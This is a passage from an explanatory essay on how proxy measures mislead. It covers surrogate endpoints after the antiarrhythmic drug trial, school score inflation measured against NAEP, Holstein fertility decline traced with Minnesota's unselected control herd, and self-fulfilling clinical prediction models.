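The new drugs had been on sale for at most about three years when the trial stopped, and some 200,000 Americans were taking them. Nobody had counted the deaths they caused, so any estimate has to apply the trial's results to people outside it. The final report's excess death rate of 4.8 percentage points would mean nearly 10,000 additional deaths among 200,000 people in ten months. But many users had not had a recent heart attack, and some were taking the drugs for different arrhythmias, so the true number could be much lower.

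In the book *Deadly Medicine*, the journalist Thomas Moore estimated that all drugs of this kind together killed more than 50,000 people in two years. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tested such claims against national statistics. Deaths from coronary disease fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no visible change when sales of the new drugs rose and then collapsed. The researchers calculated that even 6,000 extra deaths a year would have been visible.

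This is good evidence against a sudden wave of deaths from the new drugs, but weaker evidence that rhythm drugs in general were safe. Anderson and colleagues also found that total prescriptions for the wider class of drugs were falling slightly before the trial reported, so the new drugs had largely taken sales from older ones. If the older drugs were also killing people, those deaths would already have been part of the trend, and the switch might hardly have changed the national death rate. Pratt was also not neutral, since he chaired the FDA's advisory committee on these drugs in 1989.

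### Stand-in measures in drug approval since the trial

The FDA narrowed the two drugs' approved uses within weeks. According to The Pink Sheet's *LILLY DECABID AND KNOLL RYTHMOL USE SHOULD BE LIMITED TO LIFETHREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*, its advisers voted seven to three that October for the same limits on two related drugs. Sales of encainide, flecainide and their closest relatives fell 75 percent, but prescriptions for the wider class fell only 12 percent in the following year. Maloney pointed out that nobody had tested the older drugs' effect on survival in a comparable trial.

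Regulators still use surrogate endpoints. The FDA grants ordinary approval based on well-established ones such as blood pressure, because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. For serious diseases, it can grant accelerated approval based on a measure that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. A December 2022 law lets the agency require that this trial be under way before approval, which matters because patients have less reason to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from a pharmacy. In August 2025 draft guidance on cancer drugs, the FDA recommended that companies use randomized trials to check for harm to overall survival even when approval is based on another measure.

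The correction of 1989 also limited the evidence gathered afterward. Guidelines extended the warning about flecainide from people with recent heart attacks to people with almost any structural heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the broader warning mainly to the exclusion of such patients from later trials, rather than to harm observed in large studies.

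*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing data. In one comparison of patients with stable coronary disease, 9.1 percent of those on flecainide died within three years, against 19.3 percent of those on a different class of rhythm drug. In another, patients with blocked arteries did worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on an alternative. In both comparisons, doctors chose which drug each patient received, so the patients given flecainide in the first may have been healthier to begin with. Karakasis and colleagues call for prospective studies to test whether the restriction is still justified.

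## School test scores checked against a test nobody prepared for

Researchers could judge the heart rhythm drugs by counting deaths, but nobody can count what children have learned, so anyone who doubts a school test has to compare it with another test. The United States has had a suitable one since 1969, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which is given to a sample of pupils and carries no rewards.

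A school test contains only a few dozen questions about a whole subject. The answers show fairly well how much students know about the rest of the subject, as long as nobody has prepared for those particular questions. In 1951, when little depended on scores, the standardized testing pioneer E. F. Lindquist anticipated Goodhart's law by warning that a widely used test would itself become the aim of teaching. By the 1990s several US states were rewarding or punishing schools based on changes in their scores, and a federal law passed in 2001 extended a similar system nationwide.

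### What teachers do when scores carry rewards

*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) sorts teachers' responses by their effect on learning. Teachers may spend more time on instruction, work harder or find better methods, all of which can produce real learning. They may also cheat. Koretz places two other responses, reallocation and coaching, between these extremes.

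Reallocation means moving teaching time towards what the test covers. If a school takes an hour from history and gives it to mathematics, pupils learn less history, but their mathematics score still reflects how much mathematics they know. The score becomes misleading when teachers move time within a subject, from topics the test usually skips to topics it usually includes. New York's eighth-grade test made this easy. Over four years, it included six questions on an algebra standard about angles formed by intersecting lines and none on another about representing numerical information in different ways.

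Coaching exploits incidental features of the questions. One New York standard required seventh graders to compare numbers in scientific notation, and four of the five questions on it asked them to pick the largest of four numbers written that way. A teacher could tell pupils to choose the number with the largest exponent and, if exponents tie, the one with the largest number in front, a rule they could follow without knowing what an exponent is.

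Score inflation is a gain on one test that does not carry over to other tests of the same skill. It can happen when, for example, a state test covers only four of a subject's ten equally important topics and teachers shift their time to those four.

| Average percentage correct | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four tested topics | 50 | 70 |
| Six untested topics | 50 | 45 |
| State test | 50 | 70 |
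| Test of all ten topics | 50 | 55 |

Pupils know more than before, but three-quarters of the 20-point gain on the state test is score inflation. Coaching would add to that inflation by raising scores on the four tested topics beyond what pupils understand.

The state's own checks can easily miss this. To compare one year's pupils with the next year's, states usually repeat some secret questions and treat better answers to them as evidence of progress. Koretz points out that if these questions resemble the rest of the test, coaching makes them easier too, and the state counts the resulting gains as learning. Technicians discard a repeated question if its difficulty has changed much more than the others' has, but this check cannot detect a change that affects them all.

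Checking whether pupils who score high on the state test also score high on other tests is no more reliable. If every pupil's state score rises by the same 15 undeserved points, the correlation with other tests doesn't change. In Kentucky, such correlations held steady while scores became severely inflated.

### Kentucky and Texas compared with NAEP

Several features protect NAEP from the same pressures. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) reports that about 1,750 pupils from about 100 schools in each state take each test. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover far more of the subject. Trained administrators run the sessions instead of the pupils' own teachers. NAEP publishes no scores for individual pupils or schools, so officials have none to base bonuses on. NAEP is an independent measure but not a holdout, because the sampled pupils attend the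 same schools and prepare for the same state tests as everyone else.

In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a test that carried rewards and sanctions for schools. It relied mainly on written answers and practical tasks, and the legislature required it to follow NAEP's outline of each subject, so the two tests should have shown similar progress. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread around the average) on the state test but had not risen on NAEP. In a 1998 study, Koretz and Sheila Barron found that three-year gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

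Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. A draft report to the state's legislators made recommendations that would have delayed teachers' reward money by at least two years (Education Week, January 1998).

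Texas had a similar system and such large gains that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the pupils' ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP, about the same as in the country as a whole.

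The two tests also showed different racial gaps. On NAEP in 1998, white fourth graders in Texas averaged one standard deviation higher in reading than Black fourth graders, a slightly wider gap than four years earlier. On the state test, the gap was about half that size and shrinking. Part of the difference between the tests may have arisen because the state test was too easy to show how far ahead the best pupils were.

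Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state mathematics test had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on another mathematics test given a few weeks later. This could happen if some schools coached much more than others, though the sample of 20 schools is too small and unrepresentative to establish it.

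### Whether the differences were inflation

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a generic one. This is a reasonable explanation for part of the gap in Texas, but it works less well for Kentucky, where the state test followed NAEP's outline. Another critic, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, blames inflated scores on lax test security rather than high stakes. If that is right, states need tighter security more than lower stakes, but comparing scores with NAEP would reveal the inflation either way.

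NAEP is also imperfect, because its averages depend on which pupils schools leave out. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas had been excluding more pupils with disabilities. Kentucky faced the same suspicion when its fourth graders' reading scores on NAEP rose between 1994 and 1998. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported. The state test therefore helped to check NAEP, despite its own record of inflated scores.

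Researchers studied Kentucky and Texas partly because their gains looked extraordinary. To find out what was typical, reardon and colleagues compared state and NAEP trends across the country from 2009 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. They also summarized two earlier comparisons. The table adds the Kentucky and Texas reading results, converted to the same two-year scale.

| States and years | Extra gain on state tests per two years, in standard deviations |
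|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | about 0.75 |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | roughly 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Four states, 1990s | 0.08 |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.08 |
| States with comparable tests, 2009–24 | about 0.05 |

The recent figure is small for any two years, but if it persisted for a decade it would add up to a quarter of a standard deviation, about as much as smaller classes added to third graders' reading scores in a Tennessee experiment. Reardon and colleagues don't treat all of it as inflation, since some may reflect real progress on material that only the state test covers.

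NAEP is also too imprecise to detect inflation of this size in a single state. The typical error in a state's two-year NAEP trend is about 0.045 standard deviations, nearly as large as the average discrepancy. Kentucky's early reading gains stood out at once, but the researchers could see the recent pattern only by pooling 628 pairs of trends.

### Real gains in mathematics

The NAEP results that exposed score inflation also showed that some of the progress was real. In Texas, fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national gain. The state test showed even larger gains, but Texan children had clearly become better at mathematics. *Improving Student Achievement* (Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues, 2000) found significant mathematics gains on NAEP in most states. Changes in school resources could not explain these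 gains, and the researchers thought reform was the likely cause.

Much besides rewards changed in the 1990s, so a rise in scores doesn't by itself show what effect the rewards had. To estimate the effect of accountability, the economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared NAEP trends in states that already held schools accountable for scores before the 2001 federal law with trends in states that didn't, where the law changed more. They found that the law had raised fourth-grade scores in mathematics but not in reading. Publishing results may not be enough to produce such gains. Early research that Ho and Polikoff (2025) review in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* found that systems with consequences had positive effects that school report cards alone did not.

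Score inflation and learning can therefore rise together, as they do in the ten-topic example. A state that looked only at its own test would overestimate the benefit, but it would also be wrong to dismiss every gain as coaching. If schools found the time for the real gains by teaching less of other subjects, reading and mathematics scores would not show what students lost in those subjects.

### Audit items inside the state test

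NAEP cannot identify which schools have inflated scores, because it samples too few pupils and reports no school results. In 2010 Koretz and Beguin proposed building the comparison into the state test. Most questions would keep their usual style, but some would be audit items, which cover the same skills in unfamiliar ways. If pupils improved only on the familiar questions, that would suggest inflation. Teachers might also coach less if they could not predict every question.

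The design works best if the state includes audit items starting in the first year. Suppose pupils start at 50 percent on both familiar and audit items, and later reach 70 percent on the familiar items and 55 percent on the audit items. The state can then attribute about 15 of the 20 points gained on the familiar items to inflation.

But test designers may need two or three years to learn which patterns teachers exploit, and by then it is too late to measure a baseline from before teachers adapted. Suppose the designers add audit items in the fourth year. School A scores 70 on the familiar questions and 55 on the audit items, while school B scores 66 and 60. The audit items might be harder, so the gaps of 15 and 6 points do not show how much either school's scores are inflated. The state can conclude only that school A's inflation is probably about 9 points greater. If all schools had inflated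 their scores equally, the comparison would not reveal the inflation.

Early pilots detected some inflation, which varied between types of school. Koretz notes that nobody yet knows how unfamiliar an audit item should be. If it is too familiar, coaching will help with it too, and if it is too strange, it may measure a different skill. Audit items also lengthen the test, and a handful of them gives an unreliable result for a single school.

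The economist Derek Neal has suggested using two tests instead. One would change in content and format from year to year and be used only to rank schools and teachers. The other would stay consistent enough to track pupils' progress, and nobody's pay would depend on it. This would roughly double testing time, and teachers might feel pressure over the second test anyway. In the first study to find score inflation, third-grade mathematics scores were inflated by half a school year even though the district had no formal rewards or sanctions.

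States have shown little interest in either idea. In a 2020 statement quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz said that such proposals "have not affected practice". Officials have reasons to avoid both. Unpredictable questions cost more to write and provoke protests from parents and teachers, and an audit could show that gains the officials had announced were partly illusory.

### How the law changed

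Klein and colleagues published their warning about inflated scores in Texas in 2000. The following year Congress still passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which drew heavily on the Texas system. The law required states to bring all pupils up to "proficient" in reading and mathematics by 2014, with escalating consequences for schools that fell behind. It also made states take part in NAEP every two years as a condition of federal aid, which strengthened the independent measure even as the law increased the pressure to raise state test scores.

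States then found ways to soften the targets. Ho and Polikoff give the example of a Californian school with 100 pupils, 50 of them proficient, facing a target of 75 percent. An alternative rule let the school pass if it reduced the number of pupils below proficient by a tenth, which meant five more proficient pupils. California also allowed for statistical uncertainty, which lowered the number needed from five to two.

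The federal government began granting exemptions in 2011, and Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act in 2015. States still test pupils every year, but sanctions now apply mainly to the lowest-performing 5 percent of schools. States must also use measures other than test scores, and many chose chronic absence. Nearly all states count pupils' progress as well as their level.

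This was continual correction, about 14 years after the original law. But Ho and Polikoff list four complaints as background to it: the 100 percent target was unreasonable, the law ignored progress, schools neglected other subjects, and the prescribed remedies did not work. People in schools could see all of these problems without a second test. The list does not include score inflation, which they could not see without one.

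Relaxing the law also did not clearly reduce score inflation. Since 2015, state scores have outpaced NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, about the same as over the whole period since 2009. But many states had recently introduced new tests, and inflation tends to be greatest in a test's early years, so the lower stakes may still have had an effect.

Frequent new tests also make scores hard to compare over time. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states were changing tests, only 17 percent of state results were comparable across the two years. A new test may remove the old test's score inflation, but it leaves NAEP as the only continuous series.

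### The cuts to NAEP in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a NAEP long-term trend test for 17-year-olds. In March it dismissed almost all the staff of the National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP. The centre had 104 employees in January 2025 and 12 a year later, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Shrinking of Education Department research arm puts mission at risk, GAO says*. In K-12 Dive's *What will NCES layoffs mean for the Nation’s Report Card?*, former employees said they had abruptly lost access to years of work and had no chance to pass on what they knew.

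In April the board that sets NAEP policy cut back the testing schedule through 2032. Schwartz (2025), in *Fewer Subjects, Students, Data Points*, reports that the board dropped the whole writing test, twelfth-grade science and history, and one round of fourth-grade science. It also dropped state-level reading and mathematics results for twelfth graders from the next two rounds. The reading and mathematics tests planned for 2026 went ahead unchanged.

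The cuts fell most heavily on subjects that are not central to state accountability. NAEP's history, science and writing tests are among the few that could show the loss if teachers have taken time from those subjects to raise reading and mathematics scores. Federal law requires the main reading and mathematics tests but leaves science and history optional. It also requires the long-term test for 17-year-olds, yet that test has not been given since 2012.

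Without new NAEP results, nobody could tell whether the discrepancy between state-test trends and NAEP trends had changed again. It has varied from about zero in 2011–13 to 0.085 in 2013–15. Reardon and colleagues show that, after allowing for the usual discrepancy, which they calculate from past NAEP results, they can estimate a state's NAEP trend from its own scores with a typical error of about 0.025 standard deviations. That is smaller than the error in NAEP's own estimate, so an administration looking for savings could argue that state tests now make NAEP less necessary.

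The government has since restored some of what it cut. Higher Ed Dive's *Key federal education data collections under review in IES overhaul* reports that an internal review in early 2026 described NAEP as the only data collection that the governing statute requires by name. Koumpilova's *What's next for NAEP* reports that by May officials were planning to expand it, with more results for twelfth graders and in civics and science. By then the centre's parent institute had hired at least nine statisticians and analysts, seven of whom went to work on NAEP.

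In December 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, concluded that the institute still had no clear plan for its future. The Education Department replied that the report ignored the institute's successes and the benefits of a leaner agency. Lieberman (2026) reports in *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* that in November a federal judge criticized the "paper-thin" record behind the dismissals but ruled that the court could not reverse them.

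The long-term tests for younger pupils, which have repeated many of the same questions since the 1970s, continued long enough to produce results in 2026. NPR's *After years of declines, young students show gains in reading and math* (2026) reports that 13-year-olds' mathematics scores rose by 21 points between 1978 and 2012 and have since lost most of that gain. The next results are some years away. Even if officials bring back the test for 17-year-olds, they cannot test those who were 17 in 2025 at that age.

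## Dairy cattle bred for milk and the herds left unselected

Since 1964, the University of Minnesota has kept a small herd of Holsteins, the common black-and-white breed, without breeding them for higher milk yields. Researchers can therefore still examine cows of the type that American farmers milked that year. Ordinary American Holsteins now give more than twice as much milk as they did in 1960. For about 40 years they also became slower to conceive, which no breeder intended.

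### How breeding for milk changed fertility

Dairy farmers mostly use artificial insemination, so a single popular bull can father thousands of calves. They choose bulls with the help of a breeding index, which adds up a bull's predicted effects on his daughters, each weighted by its dollar value. The US Department of Agriculture publishes a national index called Net Merit. The current version values an extra pound of butterfat at $5.01 and an extra percentage point of pregnancy rate at $6 (USDA, 2026). Pregnancy rate is the share of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle. A bull whose daughters give 50 more pounds of fat gains about $250, so he easily outranks one whose daughters have a pregnancy rate a few points higher.

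When breeders choose parents for one trait, they also shift any other trait that is genetically linked to it. This is called a correlated response. Some genes affect both traits, and others lie so close together on a chromosome that calves usually inherit them together. If X is the selected trait and Y the linked one, then

change in Y = r × (gain in X ÷ σ_X) × σ_Y

where σ is the standard deviation of the genetic differences between animals. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the genetic effects on the two traits go together.

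Suppose breeders raise milk yield by four genetic standard deviations, and one genetic standard deviation in pregnancy rate is 4 percentage points. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites unfavourable correlations of 0.15 to 0.37 between protein yield and several measures of fertility, so −0.3 is a plausible correlation between milk yield and pregnancy rate. Pregnancy rate would then fall by 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 points. In *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, the USDA geneticist Paul VanRaden (2004) counts one point as four days, so cows would take about 19 days longer to conceive.

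Farmers could easily miss such a change. According to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026), genes account for only 2.9 percent of the variation in pregnancy rate between cows. Someone looking at individual cows mostly sees the effects of management and luck, while the breed's average genetic merit falls slightly each year.

### Why a farmer needed cows from outside the programme

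Between 1964 and 2004, the average milk yield of US Holsteins rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year, and cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). Farmers also changed how they fed and managed their cows in those years. A farmer in 2004 could not tell whether breeding or management had delayed conception, because practically every cow in the barn had ancestors chosen for milk and was kept in the new way.

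Geneticists with national records can do better by comparing the daughters of different bulls within the same herds. But they need a statistical model of everything else that affects fertility, and the model may be wrong.

A control line, a group of animals that breeders leave unselected, simplifies the comparison. Its cows live on the same farm as selected cows and eat the same feed in the same year. If the control cows' yield rises by 500 kg over 20 years while the selected cows' yield rises by 3,000 kg, better feeding and care explain about 500 kg of the selected cows' gain, and breeding explains the other 2,500 kg.

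Minnesota researchers started their two lines with 66 females, in pairs that shared a father (Hansen, Young and colleagues, 1979, *Health Care Requirements of Dairy Cattle. I. Response to Milk Yield Selection*). They assigned each cow to a line at random, according to *Conformation Resulting from Selection for Milk Yield of Holsteins* (Petersen, Hansen and colleagues). Every year they mated the selection line to the four available bulls with the highest predicted milk yield. They mated the control line to bulls that had been average in 1964.

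### What the Minnesota cows showed

The control cows' yield has stayed at about 6,500 kg per lactation, according to Crooker, who works with the herd. The University of Minnesota puts the gap between the control and selection lines at more than 4,000 kg. Ma and colleagues report that pregnancy rate also held steady in the control line, while in the selection line it fell along with the national average. Because both lines had the same management, they conclude that breeding for milk caused the decline.

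The flat yield of the control cows is surprising if better feeding helps all cows. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact on U.S. Dairy* attributes 62 percent of the increase in fat and protein since 1970 to genetics, which leaves 38 percent for management. Perhaps conditions at Minnesota changed less than elsewhere, or perhaps extra feed mainly helps cows bred to turn it into milk. A comparison on pasture fits the second explanation. Heins, Pereira and colleagues, in *Dairy Wellness Traits from genomic testing with a control Holstein cow population*, found that control cows gave 4,114 kg in their first lactation and contemporary Holsteins 6,563 kg, a gap of 2,449 kg rather than 4,000 kg. But young cows give less milk than older ones, so feed may not fully explain the smaller gap.

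Differences in health appeared early. In the first nine years, Hansen and colleagues found that a cow from the selected line cost $27 a year more in labour and other expenses, while spending on reproduction did not differ between the two lines. Jones, Hansen and Chester-Jones (1994), in *Response of Health Care to Selection for Milk Yield of Dairy Cattle*, followed 463 cows born between 1975 and 1990 and put the extra health cost at about $49 per lactation, mostly for mastitis, an infection of the udder. Over those 16 years, spending on reproduction rose faster in the selected line than in the control line, a difference that the first nine years of data had not shown.

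Hansen and colleagues calculated that the extra milk more than paid for the extra care, and Short reached a similar conclusion about Jerseys, a smaller breed, in *The correlated response in health cost accompanying selection for milk yield*. Neither study gave farmers a reason to stop breeding for milk.

In *What 1960's Holstein genetics look like today* (Achen, 2018), the herd's manager says that the control cows are smaller, fatter and more fertile than modern Holsteins, and less often ill. They give about 40 pounds of milk a day, about 60 pounds less than modern Holsteins. But Heins and colleagues found that the control cows had more cells in their milk, usually a sign of udder infection, even though a genetic test predicted that they would resist mastitis better. By 2017, when the researchers ran that test, breeders had been selecting against high cell counts for more than 20 years.

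Ma and colleagues also compared the DNA of the control line with that of modern Holsteins, and estimated that selection had altered about 40 percent of the genome. At one site linked to male infertility, the version that made up 99 percent of copies in the control line made up only 39 percent in modern Holsteins. However, they found no site where selection had eliminated a version. Breeders therefore still had variation to work with when they decided to select for fertility, unlike the owner of the four forest plots, who cleared all the undergrowth.

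### How the national index changed

USDA's first index, in 1971, included only milk and fat. The table uses the weights USDA lists for each version, regardless of whether a trait counts for or against a bull. Longevity includes productive life (how long a cow stays in the herd) and, in 2025, cow survival.

| Share of the index (%) | 1971 | 1994 | 2003 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, fat and protein | 100 | 74 | 55 | 35 | 39 |
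| Longevity | 0 | 20 | 11 | 22 | 18 |
| Fertility | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Everything else | 0 | 6 | 27 | 32 | 37 |

The Minnesota researchers had published evidence of higher health costs 15 years before USDA added longevity and udder health to the index, and 24 years before it added fertility. VanRaden explains that health and fertility received less attention because nobody had accurate genetic evaluations for traits with low heritability. A farmer could know that the breed was becoming less fertile without knowing which bull to avoid, because geneticists needed fertility records from a great many daughters to identify those bulls.

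They had such records because farmers were already writing down calving dates. Taylor McWhorter of the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding noted in a 2025 talk, *Modern Herds, Modern Hurdles*, that data for pregnancy rate go back to 1960, although USDA introduced the measure only in 2003. The records of individual inseminations used for other fertility measures begin in 2002.

The genetic merit of US Holsteins for pregnancy rate fell by another percentage point between 1990 and 2000, according to VanRaden. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding dates the first slowing of the decline to 1994, when productive life entered the index, and the reversal to the early 2000s. Selecting for longevity probably helped because farmers often sell cows that fail to conceive, so cows that inherit low fertility tend to have short productive lives. *Genome-Wide Association Study of Daughter Pregnancy Rate in Crossbred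 Dairy Cows* notes that the breed has not fully recovered.

*Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* points out that the pregnancy rate farmers achieve has risen more than the genetic trend since 2000, which implies that management contributed to the improvement as well as breeding. For example, many farms now use hormones to time insemination. Better management can also hide a genetic decline from a farmer who watches only how quickly cows conceive.

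### The fertility measure corrected in 2026

By the 2020s the official figures no longer showed the progress that breeders expected. UW–Madison Extension lists an estimated 0.2-point fall in Holstein pregnancy rate between cows born in 2015 and those born in 2020, despite years of selection for fertility. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which took over the national evaluations from USDA in 2013, began a review in 2024. Its *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) reports that one warning was that the fertility ratings of more than 55 percent of bulls had fallen at every evaluation for a year. New data should raise about as many bulls' ratings as they lower.

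Part of the problem was that a young bull's most fertile daughters calve first, so their records arrive first and make his early results look too good. The Council now waits until cows are about three years old before it counts their records.

The measure had also become less accurate as farm practice changed. Farmers deliberately wait after a cow calves before breeding her again. The 2003 formula assumed a wait of 50 days, with some allowance up to 70, but farms now choose their own waiting periods. A cow first bred on day 90 may conceive at once and still appear slow to conceive. The new formula estimates the waiting period for each herd and year from the dates its cows are first bred. Other changes allow for the breed of the bull, because many farmers now use beef semen on dairy cows. In McWhorter's figures, Holstein bulls accounted for only 43 percent of recorded inseminations of cows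 in 2024.

These revisions reversed the apparent trend. Young Holstein bulls averaged 0.60 points below the breed's baseline for pregnancy rate on the old measure, but average 0.67 points above it on the revised one. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding stresses that the cows' biology has not suddenly improved and that the old model had counted some effects of management as genetic.

People who revise a measure because it shows less progress than they expected may stop looking for errors once it shows what they want. The Council tested the changes on seven successive evaluations, and Interbull, an international body that checks national evaluations, approved them. This doubt applies less to Minnesota's evidence for the earlier decline, because the two lines shared a farm, so changes in waiting periods across the country cannot explain the difference between them.

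The correction has hardly altered which bulls farmers should buy. Bulls' rankings on pregnancy rate changed noticeably, but their rankings on Net Merit barely moved because fertility has a small weight. Before the revision, USDA calculated that selection on Net Merit would change pregnancy rate by only −0.2 points per decade, so the index was holding fertility roughly level instead of restoring it. Net Merit also remains a proxy for farm profit. USDA acknowledges that society may care about animal welfare but gives it no monetary value in the index, so a case of mastitis is weighted by its cost to the farmer, without counting the cow's pain.

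### The Nordic countries

Farmers in other countries had shown that a broader index could work. VanRaden notes that before 1994 only Scandinavian countries included health traits in their national indexes. In 1975 Sweden's index already covered 12 traits, while the American one counted only milk and fat. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden have selected for fertility since 1994, nine years before the United States did, and that the genetic fertility of Nordic Holstein bulls has risen.

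Nordic countries were selecting for fertility, so anyone who thought it too weakly inherited to be worth selecting for could look at their example. The same genetics applied to Nordic cows, which suggests that the United States lacked good fertility evaluations because of what people had chosen to record and analyse. But Nordic farms differ from American ones in much besides their selection index, so the comparison cannot show how much of any difference in fertility the index caused. The two lines on one Minnesota farm are better evidence of that.

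National differences may also be shrinking. VanRaden already described dairy breeding as global in 2004, and farmers around the world buy semen from top American bulls. If Swedish and American cows increasingly have the same grandfathers, a fault in those bulls will appear in both countries, and comparing the two herds will not reveal it.

### Old chickens and the limits of control lines

Researchers at the University of Alberta made the same kind of comparison in chickens much faster, in 56 days. They raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken, a 1978 strain and a commercial 2005 strain side by side, and the birds reached average weights of 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. All three strains ate the same modern feed, so breeding must explain most of the difference, though feed designed for modern birds may have exaggerated it. The comparison was this quick because earlier researchers had kept the two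 older strains going for decades.

Some control lines change along with the breed. *Association of plasma microRNA expression with age, genetic background and functional traits* describes a Scottish herd whose control cows are mated each year to bulls of average merit at the time, so the control line improves as the average bull does. Researchers can use such a herd to measure what the best bulls add, but not how far the whole breed has changed.

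The Minnesota line is a better but imperfect record of the past. American farmers began testing milk production in 1905, so the herd preserves a breed that people had already been selecting for decades, just as the foresters' unthinned plots are still plantations. The herd is also small and began with only 20 bulls. When their semen ran low, the researchers used the bulls' sons. Chance can shift the traits of such a small herd, and inbreeding tends to reduce fertility and health. That would make the control cows less fertile than their 1964 ancestors, so the comparison may understate the effect of selection. A federal store in Colorado holds enough semen of the 1960s type to breed the herd for another century, which should slow these changes. However, at the prices USDA assumes, each control cow brings in about $2,100 less milk income per lactation, after feed costs.

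In return, researchers can study traits that nobody measured in 1964. The University of Minnesota's *Unique herd of U of M Holsteins can help reduce mastitis* (2023) reports that when scientists exposed blood to components of certain bacteria, blood from modern Holsteins released less of an immune signalling protein than blood from the control cows. Earlier work had found that the control cows were better at fighting mastitis caused by *E. coli*, a member of the same group.

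The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *August 2026 Evaluations* introduced the first national US ratings for resistance to respiratory disease and diarrhoea in calves, based on more than a million health records. Those records cannot show how well calves resisted diarrhoea in 1964, but a researcher could investigate this by comparing modern calves with calves from the unselected control line.

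## Medical predictions that come true because of the treatment they cause

Researchers can see what breeding has done to Holsteins by comparing them with the unselected herd in Minnesota. A hospital that uses predictions to decide who gets a treatment usually has no comparison group, because it applies the same rule to everyone. If the treatment works and the rule withholds it, more patients die, and their deaths seem to confirm the prediction.

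An outcome prediction model is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as surviving six months, using facts such as age or test results. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, but they may reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients who are predicted to do well. In small cell lung cancer, for example, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues note in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

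Researchers usually judge a model by its discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients. The standard measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a model that predicts survival, this is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers less often check calibration, which is whether predicted rates match observed ones. If a model is calibrated, 40 percent of the patients it gives a 40 percent chance of survival survive.

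### An invented hospital with two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients. In the first group 70 survive, and in the second 40. A model trained on these records predicts 70 percent survival for the first group and 40 percent for the second. The hospital then withholds the treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50 percent. The treatment had been helping the second group, and without it only 25 in 100 survive.

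| | Everyone treated | Second group untreated | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, second group | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Observed survival, second group | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Observed survival, both groups | 55% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Calibrated? | Yes | No | Yes |

The AUC is the share of all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. At first there are 110 survivors and 90 deaths, which makes 9,900 pairs. In 4,200 of them the survivor comes from the first group and the other patient from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. It ranks 1,200 pairs wrongly and ties on the remaining 4,500, for an AUC of 0.65. After the hospital withholds treatment, the AUC rises to 0.73. The model hasn't changed, but the groups' survival rates now differ by 45 points instead of 30, so a patient's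 group better predicts whether the patient will live.

A calibration check does expose the change, since the model predicts that 40 percent of the second group will survive and only 25 percent do. But the hospital may attribute the drop to sicker patients and retrain the model on recent records, which is the usual response when a model stops fitting. The new model predicts 25 percent survival for the second group, which is below the cutoff, so the hospital keeps withholding treatment and all later data match its prediction. The new records contain no treated patients from that group, so nobody could learn from them that the treatment works.

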